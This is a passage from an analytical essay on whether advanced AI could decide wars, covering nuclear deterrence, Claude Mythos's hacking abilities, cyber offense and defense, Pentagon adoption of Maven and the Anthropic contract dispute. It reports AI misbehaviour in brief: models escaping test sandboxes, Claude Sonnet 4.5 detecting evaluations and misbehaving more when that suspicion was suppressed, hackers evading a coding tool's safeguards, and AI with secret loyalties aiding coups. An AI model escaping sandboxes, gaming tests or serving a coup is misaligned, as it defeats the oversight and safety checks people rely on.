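Not everyone who shares Geist's conclusion accepts his proof. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he might not call the problem intractable for very advanced AI. In 2025 Geist and Alvin Moon took up the general question in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, which considers limits from physics as well as from computational complexity. Such limits can rule out a machine that has a perfect view of every possible battlefield without guaranteeing that a particular country's missile trucks are safe.

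The argument about deception may be more useful in practice. Geist's book and the RAND study both discuss fog-of-war machines. Hendrycks and colleagues list these machines among their superweapons because they could hide an attacker's intentions. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this position with Geist's view that such machines could help nuclear deterrence to hold. Both uses are possible, but the defender has the easier job. Lin points out that the defender knows its own forces and can test its tricks on them. It also only has to keep a few weapons hidden, while the attacker has to find them all.

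### Whether the defender would have time

According to Winter-Levy, the answer depends on how fast progress in AI turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened country adapts. Most of the countermeasures in the table are simple, and a country can hang netting over a road without superintelligence. But it must first realize that it is in danger, which may depend on the attacker's approach.

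An attacker might get much better at analyzing the satellite images and signals it already collects without giving any sign of it, though it would struggle to hide thousands of new interceptors or sensors placed throughout the sea. Such an improvement would threaten mobile launchers more than submarines, because existing satellites can at least observe roads. Finding submarines would probably require a lot of new equipment at sea, some of it in waters where the other side could sabotage it. An abrupt breakthrough is therefore most plausible against a country that relies heavily on mobile launchers and has a weak command network.

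The Cold War offers some evidence that defenders can be slow to adapt. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people commonly realize. The submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union took years to respond, but the United States still never came close to being able to destroy all Soviet nuclear forces at once.

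Tom Stefanick, whose more recent work Winter-Levy recommends, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. Believers in a software intelligence explosion would answer that research at ten times the usual pace could fit 20 years of progress into two. But the sensors needed to find submarines would still require factories and ships, and Stefanick's forecast already allows for repeated moves and countermoves. If research sped up on both sides, the defender might lose nothing. The danger is greatest if only one side's research speeds up, which Katzke and Futerman say the case for racing requires.

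### War over a strike that may be impossible

Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that peace depends more on what leaders believe AGI can do than on what it can actually do. If Chinese leaders became convinced that an American project would soon be able to disarm them, they might attack it first, even if the project could never have done so. Mueller also describes a less alarming possibility, in which China is content to let the Americans get to AGI first, then steals the results and puts them to better use.

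Katzke and Futerman argue that such an attack would have to come before the superintelligence was ready, because a decisive advantage would mean that deterrence no longer worked. The attacker could try to keep the war small by hacking data centers and chip factories or hitting them with conventional missiles. A country could race to build superintelligence without risking an attack only if its rivals didn't recognize the decisive advantage that is the reason for racing, couldn't find the project, or thought they might win the race themselves.

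Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, since few leaders would see enough benefit to justify the risk. He is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Rendall and colleagues agree that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to launch. Precautions against a first strike also add to the danger. Trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior commanders decide when to launch. Pimpale expects these changes to begin before anyone has built the systems that would make a disarming strike possible.

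The proposed remedies depend on what people think causes the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals deter one another by threatening sabotage, which works only if data centers remain fairly easy to attack. Frelinger and Mueller propose nearly the opposite in their "AGI Rideout" strategy, published in April 2026. The strategy, which is not meant to win the AI race or slow it down, draws on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

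If Fearon is right, the Rideout strategy is the safer choice, because sabotage would have no disarming strike to prevent. But Chinese leaders who disagreed with him could fear that better protection for American data centers would take away their last chance to stop such a strike. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND essay, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, which deals with that fear more directly.

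Neither side can easily trust the other's restraint without a way to verify it. Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe have the better case for now, since the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public.

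## Claude Mythos and whether hacking alone could decide a war

Hacking depends less on factories than most other ways of attacking a country, so if better software alone can give a country military superiority, the advantage should appear first in hacking. A rough test of this idea began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at hacking to release.

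### How good Mythos was

Anthropic offered the model only to selected organizations that build or run important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the program on April 7, argued that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in a system known for its security. The roughly 50 partners received up to $100 million in free use so that they could fix their software before anyone else had a comparable tool. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in June. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that pass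 some requests to a weaker model.

That same week, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. Its report *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, and combined about 15 tests of exploitation into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend, so Anthropic's lead over a close competitor was probably a matter of months.

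The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organizations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, and raised four false alarms. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Mozilla's results are evidence against his claim. A May update from Anthropic, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, though.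 Wiblin, who is not a security expert, was "50/50" on the question in the title of his *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, after some people had called his own video about the model alarmist.

For a war, it matters more whether Mythos could beat people actively defending their network. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

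Later models soon overtook Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether an AI can complete a whole simulated operation, Mythos Preview scored 29% and its June successor, Mythos 5, scored 37%. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 could complete 34 of 50 tasks, or 68%, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The model's ordinary safeguards blocked all 50, and Anthropic relaxes them only for security professionals it has vetted. If the scores are comparable, they more than doubled in the half year after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) reported that month that an unreleased model had worked out five complete ways into major browsers and operating systems in laboratory tests. Developers have since patched the flaws it used.

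Mythos 5.2 came out in November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of its test environment. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public version, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, though Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before.

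Little visible damage has followed. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck looked at 300 flaws that Anthropic or its partners had discovered and found that attackers had used only two of them. But defenders knew about all 300, so the count leaves out anything that attackers found with their own AI. Anthropic also wasn't fighting a war and used its lead to repair software, so the case is poor evidence about what a government could do with a lead in hacking, though it is good evidence about how long one lasts.

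### Why earlier cyberattacks achieved so little

Michael Sulmeyer, a former head of cyber policy at the Pentagon, points out in the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) that people have long described cyber weapons as strategic, but attackers have almost always used them for limited, tactical purposes. He gives three reasons: attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do, classification rules hinder them, and they can't assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale.

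The effects of a cyberattack are hard to predict. NotPetya, a 2017 attack on Ukraine that Western governments attribute to Russia, caused billions of dollars of damage around the world, including at companies in Russia. Classification presumably also makes cyberattacks harder to use in a military campaign, because the officers who plan it may not be allowed to know what their own side's hackers can do.

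Sulmeyer thinks a shortage of experts has done the most to limit the strategic results of hacking, and he expects AI to help mainly with that shortage. The evidence supports him. The website Just Security reports that leading models scored near zero on expert-level hacking tests until mid-2025 and reached 60% by late fall. Chinese hackers also got around the safeguards on Anthropic's coding tool and used it against 30 companies and government agencies. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes this as the first known large hacking campaign with minimal human involvement.

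AI doesn't change the classification rules, and it can't reveal what is inside a network that nobody has seen. But having many more experts can partly make up for predicting poorly which attacks will work. If an attacker has a 50% chance of disabling each of 1,000 independent targets, it can be almost certain of disabling between 450 and 550. A government that wants general disruption can plan on that, but if its bombers need one particular radar to be off at four in the morning, the chance is still only 50%. AI may therefore make broad attacks on a society effective before it makes hacking dependable enough to support an army.

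By contrast, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that automation lets the most skilled states work faster but makes their operations more likely to go wrong or attract attention, and that human supervision would slow them down again. It says the most advanced attacks depend on creativity and deception. This argument assumes that people will remain better than AI at both, which is less certain after the progress of 2026.

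The war in Ukraine is the strongest evidence against the view that hacking can decide wars. Weisiger observes that Russia had every incentive to use its full cyber arsenal there and still never disabled Ukrainian society. On the morning of the 2022 invasion, hackers knocked out thousands of satellite modems, including some that served the Ukrainian military, but Ukraine kept fighting. An attack on its power grid in 2015 had cut off electricity for only hours. However, Russia relied on human hackers, and Ukraine had been fending them off for years. Russia's failure fits Sulmeyer's account of the past, but it is much weaker evidence about what an attacker with thousands of expert AI systems could do.

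Even those systems would have to deal with air gaps, the separation of critical computers from outside networks. Weisiger thinks no AGI could reliably get around them. Stuxnet did cross an air gap to destroy centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. But that was one plant, and crossing hundreds of air gaps on schedule would be much harder.

A country can air-gap the controls of a reactor without losing much, but a modern army that disconnects its drones, satellites and supply system gives up much of what makes it effective. Armed forces that adopt AI quickly will have more connections to protect.

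### Attackers first, defenders later

In the IST survey, 42 respondents volunteered to answer questions about cyber conflict. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 57% of them expected AI to tilt the balance toward attackers, while 88% expected it to bring significant or transformational gains for defense. The researchers take this to mean that attackers will benefit first. Almost all the volunteers (92%) also thought AI agents could already find flaws on their own. The sample is small (57% is about 24 people), but most of the volunteers were cybersecurity experts.

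They worried mostly about familiar problems. In ranking the challenges, 70% put attacks that move faster than defenders can respond in their top three, and 68% included the lower barrier for unskilled attackers. In written comments, they were more concerned about poorly secured water systems and rural power companies than about new kinds of attack. None was highly confident that operators could regain control of a hacking AI that exceeded its instructions, which should make a commander hesitate too.

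Attackers may gain first because finding flaws has become much quicker than fixing them. By late May 2026, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, who had patched 75. Most of the rest were still within the customary 90 days allowed for a fix, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Companies fixing their own code did better, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available Claude model. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from Project Glasswing between April and July and 5,500 more from its open-source scans. Over 33,000 of the total were serious.

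A patch protects only the people who install it, and armed forces will probably be among the slower to do so because they can't take a warship or a radar out of service for every update. Keeping software secret doesn't remove its flaws either. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić 2026) reports that testers using Mythos found flaws in those systems too.

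The country with the best hacking AI gets a head start on these repairs. If its rivals are four months from finding the same flaws, it has four months to fix them. But fixing flaws also takes away some of its own means of attack, because rival governments run much of the same commercial software. Once Microsoft has repaired a flaw, American hackers can no longer use it against those governments. A government that wants to be able to disarm a rival by cyberattack therefore has to leave some flaws unfixed in software its own country uses.

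Cost could keep attackers ahead for longer. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), another CNAS publication, warns that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for every system they own, while an attacker can concentrate it on one part of those systems. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, summarizes a roundtable held in July 2025, nine months before Mythos. Experts there blamed the slow spread of defensive AI more on organization and regulation than on technology. They also thought attackers had adopted AI only gradually because their old methods were still profitable.

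Defenders should do better in the long run, as they learn to remove software flaws before release. For attacks that still get through, Burdette and colleagues recommend cyber resilience, which includes the ability to keep fighting with damaged networks.

A more radical remedy is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. This used to be extremely slow; the proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written security proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found on the way. Kleppmann (2025) had explained in *Prediction* why this work suits AI so well. A small, verified program rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* anticipates software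 whose security no longer depends on a race to patch it. Galois works on formal verification, so it has an interest in this future, but the reasoning is sound.

A proof covers only the property somebody chose to prove. Some of the October proofs rule out memory errors for inputs up to a certain size. No proof stops an employee from giving a password to an impostor, and the experts at the 2025 roundtable expected attackers to turn to such tricks as code improved. AI is also adding new security flaws to code. The Hacker News cites a finding that it did so in about 44% of coding tasks.

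### What a war-deciding attack would need

Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University research center, concluded that there is no single answer to whether AI favors cyber offense or defense, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals. Winning a war is a more specific goal, and the attacker would need to get into the networks that matter, affect most of them at once, do damage that lasts long enough, and have forces ready to exploit it.

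An attacker's access to a network is usually temporary, because defenders eventually find the intruder or replace the software. Suppose an attacker needs 12 months on average to get into a network and stays for 6 months before the defender removes it. It is inside 6 of every 18 months, or a third of the time. Suppose also the enemy depends on ten such networks, and the attacker's plan works only if it is inside at least eight of them on the day the war begins. The table gives the odds for this invented case.

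| Who has AI | Time to get in | Time before removal | Share of time inside | Chance of being inside at least 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 12 months | 6 months | 33% | 0.3% |
| Attacker only | 1 month | 6 months | 86% | 84% |
| Both sides | 1 month | 2 weeks | 33% | 0.3% |

AI that helps only the attacker turns a hopeless plan into one that is likely to succeed. If AI then speeds up the defender by the same factor, the original odds return. The dangerous period is the time between the two, and its length depends on how fast defenders adopt AI. The gradual view expects adoption to be slow, but slow adoption by defenders would lengthen that period, which on this point supports the abrupt view.

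The calculation treats the ten networks as independent. But if a military buys everything from one supplier, its networks might all run the same software. One flaw might then let an attacker into all of them, and one patch might fix it everywhere. Even with no AI on either side, the attacker's chance on a given day could be as high as 33% instead of 0.3%.

After hackers break into a network, their attack still has to work and the damage has to last. The ground war against Iraq in 1991 followed more than five weeks of bombing. A cyberattack that blinded Iraq's air defenses for three days would have helped the first bombers a great deal, but it would have done little for the tanks five weeks later. Code that destroys equipment, as Stuxnet did, has a longer effect because the victim has to wait for replacements. Attackers can also strike again, though each attack may reveal a flaw that the defender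 can fix.

Finally, an attacker needs forces ready to exploit the confusion a cyberattack causes. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two US congressional committees played the American government and an AI agent played China. In the scenario, set in 2027, Chinese forces had effectively quarantined Taiwan during a huge military exercise when American intelligence detected preparations for a cyberattack. Ships and aircraft already in position could exploit even a few days of disruption. But their presence also warns the defender, who can disconnect networks and hunt for intruders. An attacker that leaves its fleet in port keeps the element of surprise but has no forces in place to follow up. Against a nuclear power, it would also have to worry about retaliation ordered through whatever part of the command network survived.

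A government might hope to win without using military forces by cutting off another country's power until that country surrendered. The outage would have to last for months, and the victim would have to believe that surrendering would end it. Russian missiles have cut off power to parts of Ukraine for far longer than Russian hackers ever did, and Ukraine has not surrendered.

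## The Pentagon's adoption of AI and whether AGI could bypass it

A government can hack its enemies with a small staff and no new factories, but to use AI in most other kinds of fighting, its military has to buy the AI, connect it to sensors and weapons, test it, and change how thousands of people work. The US military is a good place to measure how long that takes because it has more money than any rival and deals directly with the leading AI companies.

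### Money and organizational change

In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz argued that two things largely determine how fast a military innovation spreads. The first is its cost, which depends on the price of each unit and whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The second is how much an organization must change to use the innovation, for example in whom it promotes and what it trains for. Old organizations that define their main task narrowly and rarely experiment find such change hardest.

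The aircraft carrier required a lot of money and organizational change. Britain had the first true carrier in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies had moved ahead by the Second World War, largely because they had learned to use aircraft as a main weapon and not just as scouts for battleships. Suicide bombing costs very little, but older militant groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, which Horowitz attributes to their established ways of operating.

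By this theory, the Pentagon can get an AI model cheaply by licensing one that private investors paid to develop, but using it well is hard because the Pentagon has to reorganize around it. Defense analysts who accept the theory expect years to pass between a breakthrough and its effect on war. In a February 2025 conversation with Joshi, recorded in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Horowitz blamed the American lag on old bureaucracy, budgeting systems and relations between the president and Congress.

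According to the theory, a lead can last longer when the innovation requires a painful reorganization, because rivals struggle to copy it. A country that reorganized early around AI might keep its advantage for years even if its rivals had equally good models.

People who expect abrupt change object, more basically, that no earlier innovation could help with its own adoption. An aircraft carrier couldn't write the manual for carrier warfare or redesign the navy's promotion system, but AGI might do both kinds of work.

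### Maven from 2017 to the war with Iran

Project Maven is the Pentagon's best-known AI program, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces most of its history.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2017 | The Pentagon founds Project Maven, which uses AI to spot targets in drone video |
| 2018 | Google withdraws after employees protest, and the data company Palantir steps in |
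| Late 2020 | The Army's 18th Airborne Corps begins testing a targeting system in exercises called Scarlet Dragon |
| 2022 | The Pentagon splits the program between two of its agencies |
| 2023–24 | In exercises, about 20 people match a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war |
| November 2024 | Palantir and Anthropic announce that Claude will run on classified networks |
| February 2026 | The war with Iran begins |
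| March 2026 | The Pentagon orders that Maven become a permanent program with its own place in the budget |

The project produced the Maven Smart System, software that puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on a single map. An image-recognition model draws a yellow box around a possible target. The user can then compare the aircraft or missiles within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike before ordering an attack and watching the result. Language models such as Claude answer questions about this material, search thousands of detections for patterns and suggest courses of action.

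Recognizing objects in pictures was only a small part of the work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Maven, recalled that before such systems people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. Many sensors used their own data formats, and by 2024 the US command for the Middle East was feeding 179 sources into the system. Soldiers also had to work out what they wanted from it. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) attributes the result to frontline users and technology companies developing the software together. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports at least ten rounds of experiments.

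US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. The CSIS figure is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), in which the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, describes the attack as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. A lecturer on war told Fortune (2026) that strikes at this speed and volume would have been almost impossible without AI. But American forces attacked at about half this scale in 2003 with a far larger targeting staff, so the clearest gain from AI is that targeting needs fewer people.

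Targeting also no longer limited the campaign. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. According to a book on Project Maven that they cite, the program has reached 5,000 targets in a day, about 15 times that average. Good targets presumably became scarcer as the campaign went on, but aircraft and munitions were limited too. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the war had shown the need to plan operations around a 90-day picture of munitions stocks.

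Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* describes a strike on the first day that killed at least 175 people at a school next to a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. Critics blamed civilian deaths on overreliance on AI, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Out-of-date intelligence caused such errors long before AI, but a faster process may leave people less time to notice them.

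It is also unclear how much Claude contributed. Most accounts name it as the language model inside Maven, but eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* describes a June court filing in which the government credited a version of xAI's Grok. The government was defending the power supply of an xAI data center at the time, so it had a reason to stress Grok's importance.

People who expect gradual change can point out that Maven was first used in a major war almost nine years after its founding. The larger plan it belongs to, connecting the sensors and weapons of all the services, dates from 2019 and remains incomplete. People who expect abrupt change can instead count from November 2024, when a commercial model's first classified use was announced. That model was used in a major war about 15 months later.

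The Pentagon could use Claude in the war so soon because Maven had already connected the data and trained the users. This supports the abrupt view more than it may seem to, since AGI would use the same connections and users, and the Pentagon would not have to spend another nine years on them. The support is much weaker where no such system exists yet, as it would be if an AGI designed a new kind of robotic aircraft.

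### Attempts to go faster

The Pentagon's leaders agree that it has adopted AI too slowly. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy that told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means that an AI system pursues the objectives people intend. The strategy calls for the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. It also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into law, and it started seven showcase projects, each with a first demonstration due within six months. The strategy treats military AI as a race, but it still predicts that AI will redefine military affairs "over the next decade".

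Kane and Chaudhry say the department missed the July deadline for those demonstrations and has not commented on the projects' status. They argue that removing barriers was overdue, but that the Pentagon also needs people and facilities to evaluate what it buys. Without them, they argue, only a few enthusiastic offices will adopt AI, which matters because military competition depends more on how widely a force uses a technology than on who fields the best version first.

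In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay" and to ensure they are reliable and controllable. Kane and Chaudhry object that it names no office responsible for ensuring this and directs no funding to the work. Their objection is a little harsh, because the memorandum gives the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods, but the tests will still need funding and people to run them.

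Giving people access has been much easier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reports that the department opened ChatGPT and Grok to its whole workforce in September. Under Horowitz's theory, this is the easy part of adoption. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Stanley similarly says that the most successful organizations have changed how they operate rather than just automating their existing work. Elbaum would start earlier, by placing Pentagon liaisons inside AI companies and giving the military a period of exclusive access before each major release.

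The most ambitious reorganization is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026. It would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want to choose a commander by January 7 and begin operations by October 1, 2027. Each service will create its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A year is very fast for a new command, but that is only the time needed to start it, and the command needs authorization from Congress.

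Hegseth named the effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army, though Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In Horowitz's theory, civilian technology is easier to adopt because somebody else has paid to develop it. A civilian supplier can also refuse the military's terms, as Anthropic did in 2026. While renegotiating a contract from July 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "any lawful use" of Claude and drop existing restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which required Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their work for the military, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged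 the designation in court, with mixed results by mid-2026.

The military could not switch AI companies immediately. In March, Bloomberg (2026) reported that the military was widely using Maven, which included Claude, against Iran. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, explained that the department had depended on one AI company and that connecting others to classified systems took a lot of work. On May 1, the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight.

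Having eight suppliers should make the next dispute less disruptive. The June memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system the military depends on. But CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) traces the last dispute partly to different views of how reliable and well aligned the models were. More suppliers would not settle that disagreement. If the leading company in 2029 believed that its AGI was unsafe for some military purpose, the government might have to choose between a long dispute with the company and a weaker system.

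### What practitioners see as the obstacles

The IST survey asked national security practitioners what would help or hinder the military's use of AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the most common answers concerned people. Respondents said that the armed forces need a workforce that understands what AI can and can't do, and that the government lacks such experts. Many saw data as the main technical obstacle, which closely matches Maven's history. One thought success would depend "less on talent, compute, or doctrine than on data architecture", and others complained of systems that can't communicate with each other and classification rules that restrict access to data.

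About a quarter of the answers on constraints mentioned slow, outdated procurement. A large group also blamed culture, including "a culture that confuses caution with control" and almost no tolerance for programs that fail. Several respondents thought determined leaders could change this if they were willing to reorganize and let some experiments fail.

Most of these obstacles belong to the organizational side of Horowitz's theory. But the survey supports the theory less than it appears to, because people who have spent ten years in a bureaucracy may notice its paperwork more than its shortage of chips. Stanley said his "biggest fear" was keeping up with the demand for computing power. Maven's peak daily use, measured in tokens, rose about 45-fold during the Iran campaign.

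AI-risk researchers could accept all these obstacles and still expect AGI to get around them. It might do so in four main ways.

### Letting AI do the paperwork

The simplest way around the Pentagon's slow bureaucracy is to have AI do the work that slows it down. The Pentagon has begun to try this. Stanley described pilot programs in which AI drafts contracts, helps with legal advice and speeds up permission to use new software on military networks. He estimated that 90% of the language in many contracts is standard. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes another pilot program, for classification.

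AI could save a lot of time, but the steps it doesn't shorten limit the gain. The Pentagon has already cut the time it takes to choose a supplier from months to days in some cases, but getting from an initial announcement to permission to operate can still take 18 months. If 12 of those months are paperwork and AI cuts them to one, the process would take seven months, making it about 2.6 times as fast.

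Testing is harder to automate. CNAS warns that a misaligned system may behave well in tests and pursue the wrong objective only when conditions change, as they constantly do in war. Some models can also detect that they are being tested. In certain evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, versus less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often. An AGI could design better tests and run many of them in simulation, but an official would have to trust one AI's judgment of another.

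Skipping the tests might not save time either. Kane and Chaudhry argue that soldiers learn to distrust a system whose faults nobody has identified, and then stop using it.

### Suspending the rules

Leaders could also set the normal rules aside in an emergency. Under the January strategy, officials must already weigh risks "as if we were at war", and Ukraine has shown that an army adapts much faster when its survival is at stake. In exercises about the arrival of AGI, some players wanted to bypass procedure this way.

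The legal objection is that a president can't suspend every rule. The Barrier Removal Board has no power over requirements set by law, and Congress controls the money. The November memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command says that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That might be enough to start a headquarters, but the secretary can delegate only powers that the department already has.

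In a real crisis, Congress might pass whatever the president asked for within days. The law would then matter less than recognizing the emergency in time, which would be hard if AI improved steadily and experts disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. Suspending a rule also doesn't create trained people or reliable tests. The department missed its July deadline even though it had a board assigned to remove obstacles.

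### A small force or a company

A new organization has fewer habits to unlearn. Maven began with about 45 people in the Pentagon, and a small unit with AGI might do the work of a large staff, as 20 people did in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. But those 20 still relied on the rest of the Army for data, aircraft and ammunition. Maven also started outside the bureaucracy but became part of it as it grew, going through several changes of oversight and eventually getting a regular place in the budget.

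An AI company could bypass the armed forces and attack another country itself, most plausibly by hacking. It would have no legal authority to do so, and the government could seize its data centers or arrest its executives if officials found out in time. A company working secretly for the president would be harder to stop.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how AI could help a small group seize power. Seizing power has usually required many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who could refuse. If AI could replace those people, a few leaders might no longer need their consent. The danger would be greatest if AI systems were loyal to one leader, if they had secret loyalties built in, or if only a small group had access to the most powerful systems. Davidson and colleagues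 recommend that AI systems obey the law and refuse to assist a coup, that outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and that several parties share access to the strongest ones.

A bureaucracy that needs thousands of people to agree is slow, partly for the same reason that it is hard to use in a coup. Having eight suppliers reduces the risk of a coup because no single company has a monopoly on military AI. But contracts that allow any lawful use, and rules that stop a supplier from switching off its system, add to the risk by removing one point at which somebody could refuse. The June memorandum includes a promise to protect the constitutional chain of command. This offers some protection against a disloyal company or general, but less against a president, who is at the top of that chain.

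### Handing command to AI

Finally, the armed forces could let AI make the decisions. This would remove the delay caused by human commanders and their staffs, and an AI in command could also order the reorganization that human officers had resisted. One of the January strategy's seven projects develops AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it.

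CNAS expects trust to become the main limit on such uses as AI grows more capable. Until recently, commanders had little reason to give AI much authority because it wasn't good enough. A more capable system is more useful with more authority, but it can also do more damage if its objectives are wrong. Military work also makes alignment harder. Developers usually train models to be honest and harmless, while an armed force needs a system that will deceive and kill when authorized, and only then. Better AI could therefore lengthen the delay caused by distrust.

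Most practitioners also oppose giving up control to AI. In the IST survey, 96% said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, 70% would forbid AI from starting military actions that could escalate into a wider war, and 56% would forbid it from killing without human authorization. The June memorandum keeps commanders accountable for how their forces use AI. These are serious barriers to openly transferring command, although a government that feared losing a war might ignore them.

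Commanders could also lose control gradually while remaining formally in charge. If 20 people work around the clock to review 1,000 targets a day, each target gets about 29 minutes of one person's time. That falls to less than six minutes at 5,000 targets a day, and to about 35 seconds at 50,000. A human would still approve every strike, but at some point the AI would be making the decisions.

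## The Replicator drone program and the limits of production

A military whose AI chose 50,000 targets a day would soon run out of munitions. The Cipher Brief reports that American forces used more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles in five weeks of the war with Iran, about a quarter of the US stock. The Pentagon had initially ordered 350 for 2026, and at that rate it would need almost two and a half years to replace those missiles. Weisiger expects production limits like this to constrain even a military with AGI. The Pentagon has tried to ease them by buying cheap drones in bulk, starting with a program called Replicator.

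### Hundreds instead of thousands

On August 28, 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. The systems would operate in the air, at sea and elsewhere, and would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. Hicks wanted them to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The program would cost about $1 billion over two years.

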